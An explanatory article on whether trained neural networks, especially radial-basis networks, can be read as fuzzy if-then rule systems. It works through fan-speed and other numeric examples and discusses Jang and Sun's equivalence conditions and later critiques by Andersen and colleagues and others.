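# The claim that trained neural networks are fuzzy rule systems

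## Background: hidden units, fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. A fuzzy rule system is a list of if-then statements, such as "if the air is hot and humid, run the fan fast", and a method for turning their words into arithmetic. From 1993 onward, several papers proved that certain trained networks compute exactly the same function as a list of such rules. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, took a proof of this kind as a reason to stop seeing neural networks as black boxes, meaning devices that give answers without any account of how they reach them. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know what a unit inside such a network computes and what a fuzzy rule contains.

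### A network with one hidden layer

Most of these proofs concern networks with a single hidden layer, a row of units that sits between the inputs and the outputs. Given input numbers x_1, x_2 and so on, output number k is

y_k = Σ_j β_jk · f(Σ_i w_ij x_i + τ_j) + b_k

Hidden unit j multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_ij, sums the products, adds a constant τ_j (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed function f. Output k then multiplies the result of each hidden unit by a second weight β_jk, sums the products and adds its own bias b_k. Training changes the weights and biases but not f. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, a survey of work that joined neural networks to fuzzy systems, call the bias a threshold. They explain that the outputs have no f so that the network can produce values of any size, which it needs to approximate an arbitrary continuous function.

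The f of most sigmoid networks in the 1990s was the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 at z = 0, reaches 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.12 at z = −2, and never quite touches 0 or 1. With two inputs, the points where the weighted sum plus the bias equals zero form a straight line. A logistic unit outputs 0.5 everywhere on that line, values near 1 far away on one side and values near 0 far away on the other, so it works as a softened test of which side of the line an input falls on. Larger weights make the change across the line steeper. Jang and Sun introduce the curve as a smooth stand-in for a step from 0 to 1. Training by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, gets nowhere with a true step because a step is flat everywhere except at the jump.

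A radial-basis unit does not form a weighted sum at all. It stores a point c_j, its centre, and a width s_j, and the usual Gaussian version outputs

R_j(x) = exp(−‖x − c_j‖² / s_j²),

where ‖x − c_j‖ is the distance between the input and the centre. The output is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of one width and 0.02 at two. A Gaussian unit is therefore active only in a neighbourhood of its centre, whereas a logistic unit stays active over an entire half of the input space, however far from any training example the input lies.

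### Fuzzy sets and their labels

In ordinary mathematics an object either belongs to a set or does not. Zadeh (1965), who introduced fuzzy sets in *Fuzzy Sets*, observed that many everyday classes have no such sharp boundary. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but he considered the status of starfish and bacteria ambiguous. A fuzzy set has a membership function that gives every object a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. For example, Zadeh suggests that in the set of numbers much greater than 1, the number 1 has a membership of 0, 5 has 0.01, 10 has 0.2, 100 has 0.95 and 500 has 1.

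Zadeh describes such a function as precise but subjective. Someone else could give 10 a membership of 0.4 without being wrong. Jang and Sun say the same of "cold", for which different people may draw quite different curves. Membership is also not a probability. A membership of 0.2 does not mean that 10 has a one in five chance of being much greater than 1, since the number 10 is not random.

Any function with values between 0 and 1 can serve as a membership function. Engineers often use triangles or trapezoids because they are easy to compute. A Gaussian suits a concept such as "about 50 years old", which is true near one value and less true on either side. A logistic curve suits an open-ended concept such as "very large". The hidden units described above also use Gaussian and logistic functions, and the equivalence proofs rely on this.

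A linguistic label is the word or phrase attached to a fuzzy set, such as "hot", "humid" or "very large". The system computes only with the set's membership function, so renaming "hot" to "set 7" changes none of its outputs. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (Kosko, 2018) states that neither the sets nor the rules need any tie to words, and that the sets just divide up an axis. Calling a fuzzy set "hot" is therefore a claim that its curve roughly follows what people mean by the word, and this claim can be false even when all the system's outputs are correct.

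### Two rules worked through

The "if" part of a rule is its antecedent and the "then" part its consequent. An antecedent usually joins several conditions with "and", so the system uses a t-norm to combine their degrees of truth into one. A t-norm is any operation that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a third, provided that the order and grouping of the conditions make no difference, raising either degree never lowers the result, and combining any degree a with 1 returns a. Zadeh's "and" was the minimum. He also defined the product, which never exceeds the minimum and later became a popular alternative. The choice matters more when there are more conditions. If ten conditions each hold to degree 0.9, the minimum gives 0.9 and the product about 0.35. The result is the rule's firing strength, the degree to which the whole antecedent holds for a given input.

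Suppose a fan has a speed from 0 to 100, and two rules control it:

1. If the temperature is hot and the air is humid, then the speed is 80.
2. If the temperature is mild and the air is dry, then the speed is 40.

Let the membership of "hot" rise in a straight line from 0 at 20°C to 1 at 35°C, and let "mild" be whatever remains, 1 minus "hot". Let "humid" rise from 0 at 40% relative humidity to 1 at 90%, with "dry" as its complement. Now take a reading of 29°C and 65%. The temperature is hot to degree 9/15 = 0.6 and mild to degree 0.4, and the air is humid to degree 25/50 = 0.5 and dry to degree 0.5. With the product as t-norm:

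| Rule | Temperature | Humidity | Firing strength | Consequent | Strength × consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot, 0.6 | humid, 0.5 | 0.30 | 80 | 24 |
| 2 | mild, 0.4 | dry, 0.5 | 0.20 | 40 | 8 |

An additive fuzzy system takes the plain sum of the last column, 24 + 8 = 32. A weighted average divides that sum by the total firing strength, 32/0.5 = 64. (With the minimum as t-norm the strengths would be 0.5 and 0.4, the sum 56 and the average about 62.)

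Someone who had read the two rules would expect a speed between 40 and 80. The average always falls in that range, but the sum of 32 lies below both consequents because the two firing strengths add up to only 0.5. Modellers sometimes drop the division to save computation, especially during training, but Jang and Sun warn that the membership functions may then lose their linguistic meaning unless the firing strengths add up to close to 1.

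One way to make the rule strengths sum to 1 in this example is to write a rule for every combination of labels. Adding "hot and dry" and "mild and humid" gives strengths of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. Because each pair of labels is complementary, the four strengths sum to 1 for every reading, so the additive output and the average agree. The full set also covers readings that the original two rules miss. At 35°C and 40% humidity, neither original rule fires, so the additive output is 0 and the average is undefined (0/0). But a full set can be large. Jang and Sun point out that ten inputs with two labels each need 2^10 = 1,024 rules.

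Radial-basis networks offer the same choice. Jang and Sun give two formulas for the network's output, one a weighted sum of the hidden units' values and the other that sum divided by the total activation. The second formula takes more computation, but where two units overlap, its output lies between their values.

Writers use the word "additive" in different ways. Kosko's additive systems add the fired rules and then average, which would give 64 here. In the literature on sigmoid networks, an additive system stops at the sum, which is 32 here.

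### Mamdani rules and TSK rules

Both rules in the example end in a number, but the rules in the earliest fuzzy controllers used words in their conclusions as well as their conditions. According to Jang and Sun, Mamdani's system was the first attempt to control a steam engine and its boiler with linguistic rules from experienced human operators. One set of rules governed the heat going to the boiler and another the throttle. In a Mamdani rule, the conclusion, or consequent, is itself a fuzzy set, such as "fast" on the scale of fan speeds. The system cuts that set off at the height of the rule's firing strength, or scales it down in proportion, and merges the results from all the rules into one shape. It then defuzzifies the shape, which means reducing it to a single number, usually its centre of gravity.

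The shape of the consequent sets can affect the answer. Suppose "fast" has its centre at 80 and "slow" at 40, and the system scales the sets and adds them. Jang and Sun note that the result is then an average of the centres, weighted by each rule's firing strength multiplied by the area of its consequent set. If the two sets have equal areas, the fan example gives 64 again. If "slow" has twice the area of "fast", the weights become 0.3 for "fast" and 0.4 for "slow", and the speed falls to about 57, although the wording of the rules is unchanged.

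Takagi, Sugeno and Kang wanted a systematic way to generate rules from data. The consequent of a TSK rule (often called a Sugeno rule) is a function of the inputs, usually a linear one, as in "if the temperature is hot and the air is humid, then the speed is 2 × temperature + 0.4 × humidity − 4". This rule gives a speed of 80 at 29°C and 65% humidity, and 92 at 35°C and the same humidity. When the function is a constant, as in the two fan rules, the system is a zero-order TSK system. The output is normally the weighted average of the consequents, with no defuzzification step. According to *Heuristic Design of Fuzzy Inference Systems* (Ojha, Abraham and Snášel, 2019), a review of three decades of such work, Mamdani rules are easier to interpret and TSK rules approximate more accurately. The equivalence proofs for ordinary trained neural networks produce rules with numbers as consequents, so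 those rules belong to the TSK family, which is harder to interpret.

### Readable rules and opaque networks

The case for the readability of fuzzy rules began with a view about how people think. Zadeh (1973) started from the premise that the key elements of human thinking "are not numbers, but labels of fuzzy sets", and proposed describing complicated systems with variables that take words as values and with conditional statements about those words. On this view, a rule about hot, humid air is already in the form in which an operator holds the knowledge. Mamdani's controller seemed to support this, since operators' rules went into the machine with little translation. Jang and Sun counted this as an advantage over neural networks, which cannot take in such linguistic information directly. Perhaps people could also train a fuzzy system on data and then read what it had found from its rules.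 Kasabov, Kim and colleagues (1996) presented a network with a fuzzy system built into its structure, and listed among its strengths "excellent explanation facilities" in the form of "semantically meaningful" fuzzy rules. But a rule explains something to a reader only if its labels fit the curves that define its fuzzy sets, and Jang and Sun concede that one common method of keeping the number of rules down produces fuzzy sets that usually have no clear meaning such as "small" or "big".

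Neural networks had nothing comparable. By the mid-1990s engineers were using them for speech recognition, reading printed characters, signal processing and automatic control, and mathematicians had shown that they could approximate practically any continuous function. But nobody chose the weights for reasons they could state. The standard training method, back-propagation, repeatedly calculates how the error would change with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly, until the outputs are close enough to the examples. A network with three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, the size Jang and Sun draw as an illustration, already has twenty weights and biases. Each hidden unit mixes all the inputs, each output mixes all the hidden units, and no single number corresponds to anything an engineer or a doctor would recognise as a reason. The name "black box" is slightly misleading,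 because anyone with the file could inspect every weight, but there was no account of what the weights meant together. Benítez and colleagues described this as one of the major criticisms of neural networks, since no one had yet satisfactorily explained their behaviour, and offered a translation into fuzzy rules as the explanation.

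## What "equivalent" can mean

Benítez and colleagues relied on a proof of equality between "a certain class of neural nets" and fuzzy rule systems. Others in the 1990s also called the two kinds of model equivalent, but the word covers at least five different claims, and each can be true when the next is false.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Approximation | For any network there is a rule system with outputs as close to the network's as anyone wants, and the reverse |
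| Equality | The two models give exactly the same output for every input |
| Matching parts | Each hidden unit corresponds to one rule |
| Matching under training | The correspondence still holds after the models train further |
| Meaning | The words in the rules, in their ordinary sense, fit the fuzzy sets and conclusions they stand for |

### Approximation

In *On the equivalence of neural networks and fuzzy expert systems* (1992; journal article 1993), Buckley, Hayashi and Czogala proved that the two kinds of model can approximate each other. Their expert systems take fuzzy sets as inputs and return fuzzy sets as conclusions, with each set stored as a list of membership values. Any continuous feedforward network can be approximated as closely as desired by some such system, and a three-layer network can do the same for any continuous expert system with one block of rules. Despite the title,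 they concluded only that both kinds of model can approximate functions.

In *Approximations Between Fuzzy Expert Systems and Neural Networks* (1994), Hayashi and Buckley explained how to build the rules for a network whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. Their method runs the network on many points spread evenly over the input space and writes one rule per point, with the point as the antecedent and the network's output as the consequent. For a network with three inputs, the point (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) becomes a fuzzy set with memberships 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Given a new input, the system averages the consequents of the rules whose points lie nearest. Because a continuous network's output changes little over a short distance, the system can match the network to any desired accuracy if the points are close enough together. The result is a table of the network's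 outputs in the format of rules, and Hayashi and Buckley write that its fuzzy sets "have no physical meaning". The practical use they saw was training a network to imitate a rule system, since the network could run faster on parallel hardware. They did not propose replacing networks with rule systems.

Results like these follow from the fact that both families are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough member of either can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The survey *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) credits the proof for fuzzy controllers to Castro (1995). Any two families with this property can approximate each other. Polynomials have it too, but a high-degree polynomial would not normally be offered as an explanation of a network.

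Kuncheva (2000), in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?*, outlines a proof for rules with Gaussian memberships, the product as t-norm and a weighted average. The proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which sets three conditions for a family of continuous functions to approximate all the others: sums, products and multiples of its members belong to the family; for any two points, some member takes different values at them; and there is no point at which every member is zero. Gaussian rule systems meet the condition on products because the product of two Gaussians is a Gaussian times a constant. However, multiplying a system of K rules by one of L rules gives K × L rules, so the construction quickly becomes large. Kuncheva adds that the theorem guarantees that a suitable system exists but gives no method for building it.

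Benítez and colleagues objected to approximation results on the grounds that the number of rules becomes too high as the required accuracy rises. For example, rules with triangular memberships can imitate a network consisting of one logistic unit, y = σ(x), between x = −4 and x = 4. One rule is placed at each of the points −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, with the network's value there as its consequent, and each membership falls to zero at the neighbouring points. The system then joins the five values with straight lines. At x = 1 it gives 0.690 where the network gives 0.731, and its largest error is about 0.041. Nine rules, one at every whole number, cut the largest error to about 0.012. No finite number of such rules removes the error, because the logistic curve has no straight stretch, so the rules can approximate the network but never equal it. One input needs few rules, but with ten inputs and eleven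 points along each, a full grid needs 11^10 rules, about 26 billion.

### Equality, and how little it takes

The early papers used "equivalent" to mean approximation alone. Hayashi and Buckley called networks and expert systems "computationally equivalent" on that basis. *Numerical Relationships Between Neural Networks, Continuous-Functions, and Fuzzy-Systems* (Buckley and Hayashi, 1993), a survey, also describes special networks that are "numerically identical" to a fuzzy controller. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2019) reserves "functional equivalence" for models that can compute exactly the same function with relatively few parameters, and notes that universal approximation usually requires a very large number.

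Equality sounds like a demanding standard, but any network at all can meet it with a single rule. The consequent of a TSK rule may be any function of the inputs, so it may be the network itself:

If x is anything, then y = the output of the network for x.

A system with the single rule "if x is anything, then y is the network's output for x" equals the network exactly, because the membership function of "anything" is 1 everywhere and the rule always fires fully. Nobody proposes this as an explanation. But Wu and colleagues suggest using more powerful models than linear functions in the consequents, and each step in that direction leaves less of the computation in a form that a person can read.

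Less trivial equalities are also common. The table gives the conditions for five of them.

| Model | Rule system that equals it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Gaussian memberships, product, weighted average; the experts serve as consequents, and the gating scores are the logarithms of the firing strengths | Wu and colleagues |
| Fuzzy regression tree | One rule per leaf, with the leaf's constant as consequent; product, weighted average | Wu and colleagues |
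| Nearest-neighbour classifier | One rule per stored example; Gaussian memberships, product; the class of the strongest rule wins | Kuncheva |
| Parzen classifier | One rule per stored example; Gaussian memberships that match the classifier's kernel, product, weighted average | Kuncheva |
| Lookup table | One rule for every combination of labels; minimum or product; the class of the strongest rule wins | Kuncheva |

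A mixture of experts is a set of models, the experts, together with a gating function that decides how much weight each one gets for a given input. The gate computes a score g_k(x) for expert k and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of expert k = exp(g_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(g_j(x))

Suppose the score is g_k(x) = −Σ_i (x_i − c_ki)² / (2s_ki²). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so exp(g_k(x)) is a product of Gaussian memberships, one for each input. This product is the firing strength of a fuzzy rule. Dividing by the total gives the weighted average of a TSK system, and the two formulas match term by term.

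Among regression trees, only fuzzy trees, in which an input belongs to several leaves by degrees, are equal to fuzzy systems with smooth memberships. In CART, a standard method for growing regression trees, each path from the root to a leaf is a crisp rule such as "if x_1 < 5 and x_2 < 5, then y = 30", and every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the output jumps at 5. Wu and colleagues claim only that a TSK system "can be viewed as" an instance of stacking, which trains a second model to combine the outputs of several others. Ordinary stacking gives each model a constant weight, while the weights in a TSK system change with the input.

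Kuncheva's results concern classifiers, which return a class instead of a number. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new object the class of the most similar stored example. Suppose it stores one wolf print, at (1, 1) on two measurements, and one fox print, at (4, 5), and a new print measures (2, 2). With memberships of the form exp(−(x − c)²), the rule for the wolf print fires at e^(−2) = 0.135 and the rule for the fox print at e^(−13), about 0.000002. Firing strength depends only on distance, so the strongest rule always belongs to the nearest example. A Parzen classifier adds up the influence of all the examples in each class. If three more fox prints were stored and their rules each fired at 0.06, their total of 0.18 would exceed 0.135 and the Parzen classifier would answer fox, although the nearest print would still be the wolf's. Using a weighted average of the rules instead of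 the strongest rule turns a nearest-neighbour classifier into a Parzen classifier without changing the rules.

The lookup-table result has the odd consequence that membership functions can change shape without changing the output, as long as they cross at the same places. Suppose the fan from the earlier example has only the settings "fast" and "slow", and four rules cover every combination of hot or mild with humid or dry. "Hot" and "mild" cross at 27.5°C, and "humid" and "dry" at 65%. Raising a degree never lowers the result of a t-norm, so the strongest rule is the one that uses the label with the higher membership on each axis. The four rules are therefore a two-by-two table with edges at 27.5°C and 65%. The setting is the same whether 30°C is hot to degree 0.67 or 0.9. Kuncheva concludes that switching from triangles to Gaussians gains no accuracy if the curves still cross at the same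 places. Her proof needs a technical condition, which ordinary membership functions meet, to rule out curves that cross infinitely often.

Most of these rule systems are hard to read. Kuncheva considers three or five labels per variable comprehensible, but the nearest-neighbour and Parzen constructions give every variable a separate label for each stored example. A thousand paw prints would require a thousand labels for paw width alone.

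### Matching the parts, and keeping them matched

Consider a network with two Gaussian units that takes a temperature T and adds up its hidden values:

y = 80 · exp(−(T − 30)²/25) + 40 · exp(−(T − 20)²/25)

An additive system with two rules computes the same function: "if T is about 30, then 80" and "if T is about 20, then 40". Each unit has its own rule. The first rule can be replaced with two others, "if T is about 30, then 30" and "if T is about 30, then 50". The sum is unchanged at every temperature, so equality still holds, but there are now three rules for two units, and two of them have the same condition but different conclusions. Equality alone does not show which of these rule lists, if either, describes how the network works. The 1997 theorem and the results on radial-basis networks make the stronger claim that the parts match, with the number of units determining the number of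 rules.

Further training can break a match that holds at the start. Suppose the radial unit has a second input, relative humidity, and its rule is "if the temperature is about 30 and the humidity is about 70, then 80", with both memberships 5 wide. The unit has one width for all its inputs, but a training procedure for fuzzy systems may adjust each membership function separately and arrive at widths of 4 for temperature and 9 for humidity. The rule's firing strength is then 0.37 at 34°C and 70% humidity, but 0.82 at 30°C and 74%. A radial unit with a single width must give these two points the same value, because they are equally far from the centre. The match returns if the unit also gets a separate width for each input.

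Even models with identical formulas can drift apart if their training rewards different things. Wu and colleagues compare the usual error for TSK systems with the error that the inventors of mixtures of experts used in 1991. For a target y, outputs y_k and weights f_k that sum to 1, the errors are

(y − Σ_k f_k y_k)² for the fuzzy system, and Σ_k f_k (y − y_k)² for the mixture.

Suppose the right fan speed is 60 and two rules fire with weight 0.5 each. If their consequents are 200 and −80, the average is exactly 60 and the first error is zero. The second error is 0.5 × 140² + 0.5 × 140² = 19,600, so training on it would push both consequents towards 60. With consequents of 200 and −80, the model makes no mistake on this input, but a person who read its rule "if the air is hot, then the speed is 200" would badly misunderstand it. To make the rules interpretable, Yen and colleagues had already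 combined the two errors so that each rule would be a reasonable model of its own region, but Wu and colleagues judge that these algorithms need too much memory for large data sets.

### From rules to a network, and back

One network design is certain to stay equivalent to a rule system through training, because the network is that rule system drawn as a diagram. Jang published this design in 1993 as ANFIS, the adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system. Jang and Sun describe its five layers as carrying out the steps of the fan calculation in order, from the memberships to the weighted average.

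Each node in the second layer computes the firing strength of one rule, and the whole network has "exactly the same function" as the TSK system. Few of its nodes resemble the logistic units of an ordinary network, and Jang and Sun call it an adaptive network, a broader class that includes ordinary networks too. Training alternates between finding the best consequents by least squares, with the memberships fixed, and adjusting the memberships by gradient descent. Buckley and Hayashi (1993), in *Hybrid Neural Nets Can Be Fuzzy Controllers and Fuzzy Expert-Systems*, also start from a given set of rules and construct a network that computes the same outputs.

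The words in such a system come from a person. An operator can supply the first rules, as in Mamdani's controller, and Jang and Sun observe that training can then refine the curves, a job that previously took lengthy trial and error. The labels are meaningful at first, but nothing in the procedure preserves that meaning. Gradient descent may move the peak of "hot" from 30°C to 18°C if doing so reduces the error. The network and the rules would still agree on every output and match part by part, but the label "hot" would no longer fit its curve, so the claim about meaning would be false.

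ANFIS can also start without an operator. Jang and Sun demonstrated this by training it to predict a chaotic series of numbers from four earlier values. They gave each input two membership functions, which made 16 rules and 104 adjustable numbers, and trained on 500 examples. The error, as a fraction of the series' standard deviation, was 0.007, compared with 0.02 for a back-propagation network with about 540 parameters. Jang and Sun say that the initial settings used no prior knowledge of the series. The result is good evidence that the method is accurate, but the rules don't represent anyone's concepts. A decision tree can also supply the starting rules. Wu and colleagues describe how Jang turned each test in a CART tree into a logistic membership function before training. They expect this to produce shorter rules, since a path through a tree often tests only some of the inputs.

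Translating an ordinary trained network into rules means finding a label for each curve after training has given it whatever shape and position reduced the error, and there may be no label that fits. Kuncheva describes this difficulty using a lemma by Klawonn and Klement, which she extends. Two rules, one the negation of the other, can exactly reproduce any boundary between two classes that a curve y = f(x) can describe. Two rules are few enough to read, but the proof builds their membership functions from f itself, so the functions take on its irregular shape and correspond to no word. Triangular membership functions would be easier to name, but a designer may need many of them on each axis, and therefore far more rules, to reach the same accuracy.

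## Radial-basis units as fuzzy rules

Labels are easiest to find for radial-basis networks, because a Gaussian curve already has the shape one would draw for a phrase such as "about 30". Jang and Sun published the translation, which is at its core one line of algebra, in a four-page 1993 paper called *Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems* ("fuzzy inference system" is another name for a fuzzy rule system).

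### A Gaussian unit is a product of Gaussian sets

For a unit with two inputs, centre (c_1, c_2) and width s, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of two squared differences. As in the gate of a mixture of experts, the exponential of this sum is a product of exponentials, so

exp(−[(x_1 − c_1)² + (x_2 − c_2)²] / s²) = exp(−(x_1 − c_1)² / s²) · exp(−(x_2 − c_2)² / s²)

The left side is the output of the hidden unit. Each factor on the right depends on a single input and lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the membership function of a fuzzy set, "near c_1" or "near c_2". If the t-norm is the product, the right side is the firing strength of the rule "if x_1 is near c_1 and x_2 is near c_2, then y is f", where f is the weight from the unit to the output. Each additional input adds another factor and another condition to the rule.

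As a check, consider a unit with centre (0, 0) and width 1, and the input (1, 0.5). The squared distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the unit outputs e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.287. In the rule, x_1 is near 0 to degree e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 and x_2 is near 0 to degree e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.779. Their product is also 0.287.

The equality depends on combining the memberships by product. The minimum would give 0.368 both here and at (1, 0), which is closer to the centre. Points with the same firing strength form a square around the centre under the minimum but a circle for a radial unit, so no choice of width makes the two agree.

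The equivalence also depends on the Gaussian if the unit measures ordinary distance and the rule uses the product. Wu and colleagues suggest that any other radial function would work if the membership functions had the same form, but 1/(1 + r²), where r is the distance, is a counterexample. Like the Gaussian, it is 1 at the centre and falls off smoothly. At (1, 0.5) the radial unit would output 1/2.25 ≈ 0.444, while the two memberships would be 0.5 and 0.8, with a product of 0.4. For the unit and the rule to match everywhere, the function g of squared distance must satisfy g(u + v) = g(u) · g(v). The only continuous functions that do so and fall off with distance are decaying exponentials of squared distance, which are Gaussians.

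### The five conditions

The 1993 paper lists five conditions for the network and the rule system to be equivalent:

1. The network has as many hidden units as the rule system has rules.
2. The consequent of each rule is a constant.
3. Within each rule, the membership functions are Gaussians of the same width.
4. The t-norm is the product.
5. Both models use the same method, either the weighted sum or the weighted average, to get the final output.

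Under these conditions, every parameter of the network corresponds to part of a rule. A unit's centre gives the positions of the rule's fuzzy sets, its width gives their spread, and its output weight is the rule's conclusion. The translation is exact and produces one rule per unit, regardless of the number of inputs. Each rule has one condition per input, so a network with 20 units and fifty inputs becomes 20 rules with fifty conditions each.

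The condition on the final output needs the most care when reading the rules. Suppose a network sets the fan speed from temperature alone, with centres at 20°C and 30°C, a width of 10 for both units, and output weights of 40 and 80. Its rules are "if the temperature is about 20, then the speed is 40" and "if the temperature is about 30, then the speed is 80". At 30°C the second rule holds completely, but the first still fires at e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the weighted average is 69 instead of the 80 a reader would expect. A network that uses the plain sum gives 95, which is higher than either rule's conclusion. With widths of 5 the two sets hardly overlap, and the weighted average at 30°C is 79.

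For this reason, Steele and Godjevac (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Artificial Neural Networks and Fuzzy Logic*, warn against reading a weight as the independent conclusion of its rule. They propose feeding each centre to the trained network and taking the output as the conclusion. In the fan example this gives "if the temperature is about 20, then the speed is about 51" and "if it is about 30, then the speed is about 69". These rules correctly describe the network's behaviour at the centres, but the network doesn't compute with them. Putting 51 and 69 back into the weighted average would give 64 at 30°C instead of 69, because the overlap would pull the answer towards the middle a second time. Steele and Godjevac give a formula that recovers the exact output from the new conclusions, but it first has to undo the overlap by inverting a matrix. The weights therefore make the arithmetic exact,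 while the outputs at the centres are the conclusions a reader would expect. The two coincide only when the fuzzy sets barely overlap.

### The extension to the full TSK model

Training broke the equal-width condition in the earlier example, where it gave a rule a width of 4 for temperature and 9 for humidity. Inputs usually come in different units, so the condition is more restrictive than Jang and Sun suggested when they called their constraints "minor" in 1995. With a width of 5 for both inputs, the rule would treat a departure of 5°C as equal to one of 5 percentage points, which is not how an operator would use the word "about".

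Steele and Godjevac show that rescaling the inputs solves the problem. For the rule with widths of 4 and 9, the unit divides the temperature and its centre by 4, and the humidity and its centre by 9. Both widths are then 1, so the unit is radial again. But the scaling factors are inside the exponential, so a network cannot learn them by the fast least-squares step that finds its output weights, and needs a slower method such as gradient descent. Steele and Godjevac trained both versions to steer a mobile robot around obstacles. Both controlled the robot satisfactorily, and the version with separate widths learned slightly faster.

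Hunt, Haas and Murray-Smith made this and two other changes in 1996, in *Extending the Functional Equivalence of Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems*. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the extended network differs from the standard one in three ways:

- Each unit can have a different width for each input.
- A unit can receive only some of the inputs. Its rule then has fewer conditions, such as "if the temperature is about 30" with no mention of humidity.
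- The output value of a unit can be a linear or nonlinear function of the inputs instead of a constant.

The equivalence no longer requires two of the original conditions, constant consequents and equal widths within a rule. It still requires equal numbers of units and rules, Gaussian fuzzy sets, multiplication to combine memberships within a rule, and the same method of computing the final output in the network and the fuzzy system. It now covers the full TSK model, the type engineers most often fit to data.

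Linear consequents make each rule more informative, but they also make it easier to misread. Suppose two rules have sets of width 1 and the system takes the weighted average:

- If x is about 0, then y = 2x + 1.
- If x is about 2, then y = 6 − x.

Near 0 the output should rise by 2 for each unit of x, and near 2 it should fall by 1. At x = 1 both rules fire equally, and the output is 4, halfway between their conclusions of 3 and 5. The slope there is 2.5, steeper than either rule's line, because the weights are shifting quickly from the lower line to the higher one. This matters in control engineering, where a designer may use a single rule as a model of how the system responds near one operating point. Johansen, Shorten and Murray-Smith (2000), in *On the Interpretation and Identification of Dynamic Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Models*, write that such models are not always easy to interpret, especially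 when engineers derive them from experimental data. Ideally, they say, the model should predict accurately overall and each rule should also be close to the system's local linear behaviour. Murray-Smith had helped prove the extended equivalence four years earlier.

The conditions also don't restrict where the fuzzy sets come from. *Universal Approximation Using Shuffled Linear Models* (2013) uses the equivalence to extend one of its theorems to TSK systems whose Gaussian sets have randomly chosen parameters. A randomly drawn rule such as "if the temperature is about 17.3 and the humidity is about 81.6" meets the conditions as well as one an experienced operator wrote.

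### Four rules that share four fuzzy sets

Each rule so far has had its own fuzzy sets, but people who write rules by hand define a set such as "hot" once and use it in several rules. Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argued that the five conditions overlook this practice.

Their example rule system has two inputs, two fuzzy sets for each input, and one rule for every combination of those sets, like the fan system with all four rules.

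All the memberships are Gaussian, the t-norm is the product, and the output is the weighted average. Because each set appears in two rules, the equal-width condition forces all four sets to have the same width. "Hot" must be as wide as both "humid" and "dry", and so must "mild". Andersen and colleagues call this unusual, since designers normally choose each set's width separately. The system still meets all five conditions, and it converts into a radial-basis network with four units whose centres are at the corners of a rectangle.

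Training then adjusts the network. It can move each centre in any direction and change each width, with no constraint to preserve the rectangle. The numbers below are invented, but they show the kind of result to expect. Each centre is written as temperature in °C, then relative humidity in per cent.

| Rule | Centre and width before training | Centre and width after training | Speed after training |
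|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and humid | (30, 70), 10 | (33, 74), 8 | 90 |
| Hot and dry | (30, 40), 10 | (26, 37), 12 | 60 |
| Mild and humid | (20, 70), 10 | (21, 66), 9 | 50 |
| Mild and dry | (20, 40), 10 | (17, 45), 11 | 20 |

The trained network can still be translated back into rules, but the four original sets are no longer enough. The simplest equivalent rule system has eight, one for each condition in each rule. "Hot" is now centred at 33°C in the rule for humid air and at 26°C in the rule for dry air, so a temperature of 26°C is hot to degree 0.47 by the first definition and to degree 1 by the second. The dry rule's "hot" is even closer to the humid rule's "mild", centred at 21°C, than to the humid rule's "hot". Andersen and colleagues remark that two definitions of the same word for the same input "would generally be considered confusing".

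The trained network cannot generally be converted back into the original rule system because it has more adjustable numbers. The rule system has nine: four centres, one common width and four speeds. The network has sixteen: two coordinates, a width and an output weight for each of its four units. Training adjusts all sixteen, so nine numbers cannot represent the result unless the trained values still satisfy the rule system's constraints.

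Andersen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence requires a sixth condition, that each membership function appear in only one rule. They called this the unary dependency restriction and argued that it would make the equivalence unusable for almost all fuzzy systems, since most use each membership function in more than one rule.

This overstates the problem in one respect. The network equals a rule system with four shared sets before training and one with eight sets after training. Both rule systems have four rules and meet all of the original conditions. The example therefore shows that training can change the rule system's vocabulary, not that two models can satisfy the conditions and give different outputs. The change is still a serious loss for a designer who wanted to keep the original vocabulary.

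### Holding the centres on a grid

Andersen and colleagues proposed replacement conditions to preserve shared sets. They still required equal numbers of units and rules, constant consequents, Gaussian sets combined by the product, and the same method for computing the final output. They no longer required equal widths within a rule, and gave each unit a separate width for each input. They also required the centres to lie on a grid, with units on the same grid line sharing their width for that input.

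In the fan example, one grid line marks the centre of "hot", and the units for both hot rules sit on it. Training can move the line from 30°C to 28°C, but it must move both units together, so "hot" still has a single definition. This requires little change to the training procedure. Jang and Sun's survey gives the derivative for a parameter that several nodes share as the sum of the derivatives from those nodes. If a higher centre for "hot" would reduce the error through the humid rule by more than it would increase the error through the dry rule, the centre moves up for both rules.

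The restriction keeps the number of fuzzy sets small. With three inputs and three labels for each, a full grid has 27 rules but only nine fuzzy sets, while 27 rules with separate sets would have 81. The network is also less flexible. The four-unit network on a grid has twelve adjustable numbers (four centres, four widths and four speeds), compared with twenty if every unit could choose its own centre and width for each input. The number of rules in a full grid also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which a scattered arrangement avoids.

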